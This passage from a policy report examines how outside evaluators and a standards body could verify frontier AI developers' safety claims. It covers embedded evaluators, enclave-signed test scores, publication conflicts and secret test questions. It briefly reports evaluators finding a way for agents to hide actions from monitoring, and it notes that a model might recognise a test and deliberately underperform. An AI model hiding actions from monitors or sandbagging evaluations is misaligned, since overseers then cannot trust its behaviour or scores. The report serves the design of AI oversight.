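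METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and the two found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. With continuing access, they could have repeated the attacks.

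Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence for this reason. The American nuclear regulator already does this, with at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. An AI evaluator would draw on internal systems, documents and conversations with staff. Comparing these sources can reveal errors in any of them, for example when an engineer describes a practice that the written policy forbids. But the evaluator would also overhear conversations unrelated to the review, and staff may speak less freely when an evaluator is present.

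#### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak directly to staff and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

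Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A consulting firm that helps its clients deploy AI may struggle to meet that standard. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free tokens for using their models.

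Accenture also plans to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It will therefore have to keep each client's know-how from the others, as an international body would.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Depending on the task, the four organizations can see versions of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes this list from the company's announcement. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo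 and describes Transluce's terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful answers | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring depends on further agreement |
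| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

These reviews go deeper than ordinary pre-release tests, but they don't give evaluators the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting than to inspection, since its main readers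 are the people whose work it examines.

If a standards body had to negotiate each review separately, it would probably get similarly uneven terms. Its treaty could instead set minimum terms for every developer, covering which systems and staff reviewers can access and how long they can stay.

### A signed score from protected hardware

Hardware and cryptography can replace some of the trust that these reviews require. Suppose the body wants to test a model on 500 questions without revealing them to the developer, who wants to keep the model's weights secret from the body.

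The developer first computes a hash of the weights, the kind of fingerprint suggested earlier for transcripts, and sends it to the body. With a standard method, the hash is 64 characters long even for a terabyte of weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The hash is called a commitment because the developer cannot, in practice, find different weights with the same hash.

The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the body sends the encrypted questions, to a computer with a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Inside the enclave, a program that both sides have inspected decrypts the weights, checks their fingerprint against the commitment, runs the model on the 500 questions and marks the answers. It then deletes everything except the score.

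Finally, the processor uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program. The body checks the signature using information that the chip's manufacturer has published.

If the hardware is sound, the body knows that this program ran these questions on these weights and produced this score. It does not know whether customers use the same weights, because the developer could have committed to a tamer model and released another. Even when the developer is honest, a little further training changes the fingerprint, so each new version needs its own commitment and test.

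The score also doesn't show how well the test measured the model's abilities. The model might do better with other instructions, extra tools or more time to reason, or it might have recognised the test and deliberately done badly.

To check the released model, the body could require the servers that answer customers to use protected hardware and report the fingerprint of the weights they are running. A cheaper method is to send questions from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the committed weights. If the developer used a different model for 5 per cent of requests, and the comparison always recognised the substitute, the chance of catching it with 60 random questions would be:

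1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

In practice it would be lower, because a model can give different answers to the same question, which makes a substitute harder to recognise. Neither method would find a more dangerous model running on computers the developer had not declared.

The parts of this system exist, and chipmakers already sell AI processors with protected modes. But in October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret signing keys from protected processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has on its own premises. The body could seal the machine and monitor it with cameras, or the two sides could use a data centre that neither controls. With the second option, the weights would have to leave the developer's site, although in encrypted form.

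In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues also noted that secure enclaves still required every party to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools needed to handle large computations more efficiently. One such tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would remove the need to trust the chip by proving mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret inputs. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so using one for a long test of a frontier model is impractical for now.

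*Frontier AI Auditing* reaches a similar conclusion about verification as a whole. It defines four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. A standards body could test signed scores on a few models now, but would still need inspectors to find out which models a developer has and how it uses them.

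### When the developer controls the room

During the METR and Redwood exercise, OpenAI controlled the building and the researchers' devices, and its staff accompanied the researchers. The researchers gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

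Critics make the same complaint about the November agreements. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research team and can choose which staff the team can speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. With these powers, a developer could steer a review away from a problem without lying.

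Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected, according to thezvi. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, so they have their own dispute with the company. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

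A developer needs some control because it cannot let visitors connect unknown devices to the network that holds its weights, or leave with a description of an unfixed vulnerability. The remedies below leave the developer in charge of its building but make evidence harder to hide or change.

Reviewers could put their notes in escrow. At the end of each day, they would encrypt a copy and deposit it with a third party. Neither the reviewers nor the developer could open it alone. If the developer later denied that a safeguard had failed a test, an arbitrator could open the notes from that day. The reviewers have to deposit the copy before the developer screens the notes, because the developer may otherwise have already removed the disputed passage. Spies would also be tempted to steal the notes, so the third party should destroy them once the period for disputes has ended.

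If a reviewer uses a laptop issued by the developer, the developer's managers can see what the reviewer is searching for, which gives them time to prepare. IAEA inspectors bring their own instruments, but a developer will worry that a reviewer's laptop contains a hidden transmitter. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have faced a similar problem with instruments for examining warheads, and one solution is random selection. The body could bring ten identical laptops and let the developer choose nine at random to take apart, leaving the tenth for the review. If the body had tampered with one of the ten, the developer would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. At €2,000 each, the laptops would cost €20,000, little compared with the $400,000 spent on computing in the Hugging Face investigation. The tenth laptop would stay on site under seal, and the two sides would destroy its storage together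 after the review.

Using their own laptop would not help reviewers if the developer gave them false or selectively chosen data. Reviewers should therefore choose their own samples of logs and transcripts, and ask staff from different teams about the same events. For the same reason, they should not rely only on the developer's models to analyse its records.

Reviewers also need the right to report refusals. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason not to, and that it share this reason with the evaluators. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly provides this right. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

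A standards body could keep a register of every request, with the date, the answer and the reason for any refusal. If a developer claimed that its monitoring caught 99 per cent of attacks but would not show the test results, the body would treat the claim as unproven, so the developer would gain little by refusing.

Some refusals are reasonable, for instance when a file contains customers' data or legal advice, so a count of refusals without the reasons could make a careful developer look evasive. An independent expert could settle disputes about the reason, as with the second opinions suggested for member governments. The body should also set a deadline, such as ten working days, and record any request still unanswered by then as refused.

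## Publishing standards that rest on secret evidence

A standards body may learn secrets inside a developer, but it eventually has to write a rule that others can read. Suppose it decides that a model may give useful help with no more than 20 of 100 hazardous requests. Developers need to know the limit to meet it, and an outside biologist may want to argue that 20 is far too many. But the body may have based the limit on transcripts that would help malicious readers make a pathogen. If it publishes only the rule, everyone else has to trust that the evidence supports it.

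### How the OPCW releases information

Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General may publish three kinds of non-confidential information without asking the member states each time. These are general information not about a particular state, basic facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state that has requested publication or agreed to it. Member states approve a list of what counts as general information, which can include the methods and technology inspectors use.

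Confidential information goes through more steps, even when the recipient is another international organisation rather than the public. The Director-General drafts a proposal and consults the parties concerned. Where possible, staff first make the material less sensitive by leaving out secrets the recipient does not need, then reclassify the result. If the information came from a state or refers to one, the Director-General must obtain that state's written consent. The Executive Council or the full conference of member states then decides whether to release it, unless the state concerned has requested or agreed to the release. The Director-General may also attach conditions, such as requiring the recipient to return the material after a set period or to view it only on a screen during a meeting.

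A state may not refuse consent in order to escape its obligations, but the release procedure provides no way to overrule a state that does so. A standards body that copied the procedure would let a developer block publication of the evidence against it. An independent reviewer could instead decide whether a less sensitive version, such as a score without the transcripts, still contains anything the developer is entitled to protect.

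A standard seems to belong in the first category because it applies to all developers without naming any. However, a general statement from the OPCW could refer to any of 193 members, while one about frontier AI could refer to only a few leading developers, which makes its subject easier to identify.

### What a published threshold reveals

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, could each plausibly have a model that can plan an attack on a power grid. An observer gives each a 20 per cent chance of having one, independently of the others. The body reviews A in confidence, but the observer hears about the visit. A month later the body tightens its threshold for this capability. Suppose it had an 80 per cent chance of doing so if it found the capability at A, and a 10 per cent chance, for unrelated reasons, if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A has the capability is now:

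(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

The new rule does not mention A, but the observer's estimate for A has more than tripled. If the body leaves the threshold alone, that estimate instead falls to about 5 per cent.

The body can weaken the inference by hiding which developer it reviewed. It can also wait for a scheduled revision, when it is more likely to have tightened the threshold anyway (a 40 per cent chance in the table, instead of 10). Or it can review all three developers together and announce one change afterwards.

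| What the body does before tightening the threshold | Observer's estimate that A has the capability |
|---|---|
| Reviews A openly and acts at once | 67 per cent |
| Hides which of the three it reviewed | 36 per cent |
| Reviews A openly but waits for a scheduled revision | 33 per cent |
| Reviews all three as a batch | 36 per cent |
| Reviews all three and waits for a scheduled revision | 27 per cent |

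Batching does more to hide who has the capability than to hide that somebody has it. After a batch review and an immediate change, the observer can be 88 per cent sure that at least one of the three has it. Rivals can also infer more than the public, because they know what their own models can do. If B knows that it lacks the capability, its estimate for A is 45 per cent. If B and C both lack it and share that information, their estimate for A returns to 67 per cent.

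A more serious problem with delay is that other developers keep releasing models under a threshold the body believes is too weak. The body could require developer A to fix its own model immediately and change the public rule later, but this would not help if developer B was about to reach the same capability. When the danger is urgent, the body should change the rule immediately and accept that observers will guess why.

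Broader categories conceal what the body found, but they leave developers less sure what to test for. If the new rule covered four kinds of attack on infrastructure, and the observer had no reason to suspect one more than another, the 67 per cent would be split into about 17 per cent for each. Exact numbers can also reveal details. From a limit of 43 per cent, readers may infer that some model scored close to 43. A round number reveals less and seldom makes the rule worse.

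### Secret test questions

A standard can describe a test without publishing the questions. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to answer them, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it would have reason to train the model to fail, because a low score allows it to release the model. Suppose a model can help with 40 of the 100 hazardous requests in a test, and the limit is 20. A developer that has seen 60 of the requests trains the model to fail all of them. If the model still helps with 40 per cent of the remaining 40, it scores 16 and passes, but it will help with other hazardous requests as often as before.

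People can doubt a score even when nobody has cheated. Epoch AI, a research institute, had mathematicians write several hundred difficult problems for a test called FrontierMath, and kept nearly all of them private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. It later became public that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which many of the mathematicians had not known. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of o3's announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

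Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. When Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The lower score therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

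Comparing a model's score on 50 problems with its score on another 250 can reveal only large differences. If the model solves a quarter of the problems, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about six percentage points on the 50 and about three on the 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A developer that has the questions can also hire mathematicians to solve them. A standards body should therefore withhold the questions and solutions from developers, run the tests itself or inside protected hardware, and publish the names of everyone who paid for a test or saw it in advance.

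Developers can also exploit a test by taking it many times. According to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*, a 2025 paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing one. The paper accused the site of letting large companies withdraw poor scores. The site denied treating anyone unfairly and said its policy on early testing had long been public.

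Keeping the questions secret would not stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. If 27 equally good versions each had a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 60 per cent by luck. The body should limit the number of attempts and publish every score, or at least the number of attempts.

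### The American framework

The United States has gone further and kept the rules themselves secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order leaves the director of the NSA to decide which models are covered and allows officials to classify the process for deciding, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details.

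Some of the framework's contents came out within days. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed at the White House said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the text on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the records. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. The index still reveals that the withheld records include a seven-page framework dated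 31 July and 28 messages about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

The government has a reasonable case for withholding some of this. It says it derived the list of partners from developers' confidential customer lists, and a foreign intelligence service could use the names to choose whom to attack. A detailed account of the tests would help a developer prepare a model to pass them. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the United States would want to keep early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities private anyway, because it could be strategically valuable. The column also concedes that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods.

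Those who want the framework published are mainly concerned about unchecked power. Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch can now choose which companies release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Smaller companies also object that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, which reports that a coalition of left and right wants the text published.

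The case for disclosing the general rules is stronger. Three of the companies with the most to gain from gaming the framework saw it in draft, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors and critics. The government could still withhold the partner list and the test methods while publishing the rest. An international body would be even less able to keep its rules secret, because regulators in every member state would need to read a standard before applying it.

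### What outside evaluators may publish

The same conflict arose in autumn 2026 over reviews by outside evaluators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

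Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research had not allowed that disclosure.

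Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, Anthropic can ask METR for redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), demands that evaluators have full editorial control and be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

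Developers can also influence a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. They said they stood by their findings and had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their drafting and redactions. The evaluators had little law to rely on because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the break-in did not trigger California's reporting requirement, which covers only narrowly defined critical incidents.

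The industry makes a similar argument about deterrence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum represents companies that would rather avoid penalties, but its warning is plausible for voluntary sharing. The Forum's agreement lists nine permitted uses of shared information, and none expressly covers writing a public standard. A standards body that received information on those terms might know about a danger but be unable to set a rule against it.

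Publication was still an open question at the end of the year. According to Reuters, the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies nevertheless agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

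### Four compromises

A standards body has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four of them, and its entries are judgements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria, classified methods | Whether the rule is sensible and who has to follow it | They cannot check whether the tests measure what the rule describes |
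| Redacted reports | The reasoning, apart from the gaps | The developer may remove criticism along with secrets |
| Delayed release | Eventually, nearly everything | The rule may have done its harm by then |
| Second cleared panel | Whether independent experts agree with the body | They have to trust the panel |

American export controls are a precedent for combining public criteria with classified methods. For decades they have used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and an earlier American rule used 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this figure before it starts training, but it can also stay just under the limit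 or add dangerous abilities later with a little further training. De Mooy therefore treats computing as a first screen, to be followed by tests of what the model can do.

She also wants the government to announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction, and to publish yearly statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews. Developers could then see whether reviewers were treating them consistently. But with only three developers, even anonymous statistics may identify one, so a standards body could combine several years of data or leave out the dates. It should still disclose that a restriction exists, because customers need to know why a model is missing or limited.

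A third party could redact reports using an agreed list of categories, as with reviewers' notes from a clean room. The published version should mark each gap with its category and approximate length. To discourage subtler pressure from the developer, the evaluators could also log every change it requests, including changes of tone, and publish the log a year later with the secrets removed.

Delayed publication suits material that stops being sensitive at a clear point. An incident registry could publish an account of a flaw once users have installed the repair, and the body could release old test questions when it replaces them, unless they are hazardous. Outsiders could then check the questions for errors and decide how far to trust the earlier scores. But delay can make disclosure useless. Protect Democracy argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the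 value of the American records "is measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to vote on related legal protections by 30 September. The government replied a month after that date.

The body needs a second panel for evidence that will never be safe to publish. Its members would have clearance to read the original transcripts, not just the staff's summary, and would try to reach the same conclusion independently. If the staff made a serious error in one standard out of ten and the panel caught 70 per cent of such errors, about three standards in 100 would still contain a serious error. At the rate assumed earlier, five extra readers would add about 2.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak, or about 0.6 points if they had access for only three months.

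The head of the body should not choose the panel, because the panel's job is to find mistakes made by the head's staff. The head might pick experts who agree too readily, and their approval could make a weak standard look well supported. The panel should publish its vote and as much of any dissent as it safely can. An urgent standard could take effect before the panel finishes its review, but would lapse after 90 days unless the panel confirms that the evidence supports it.
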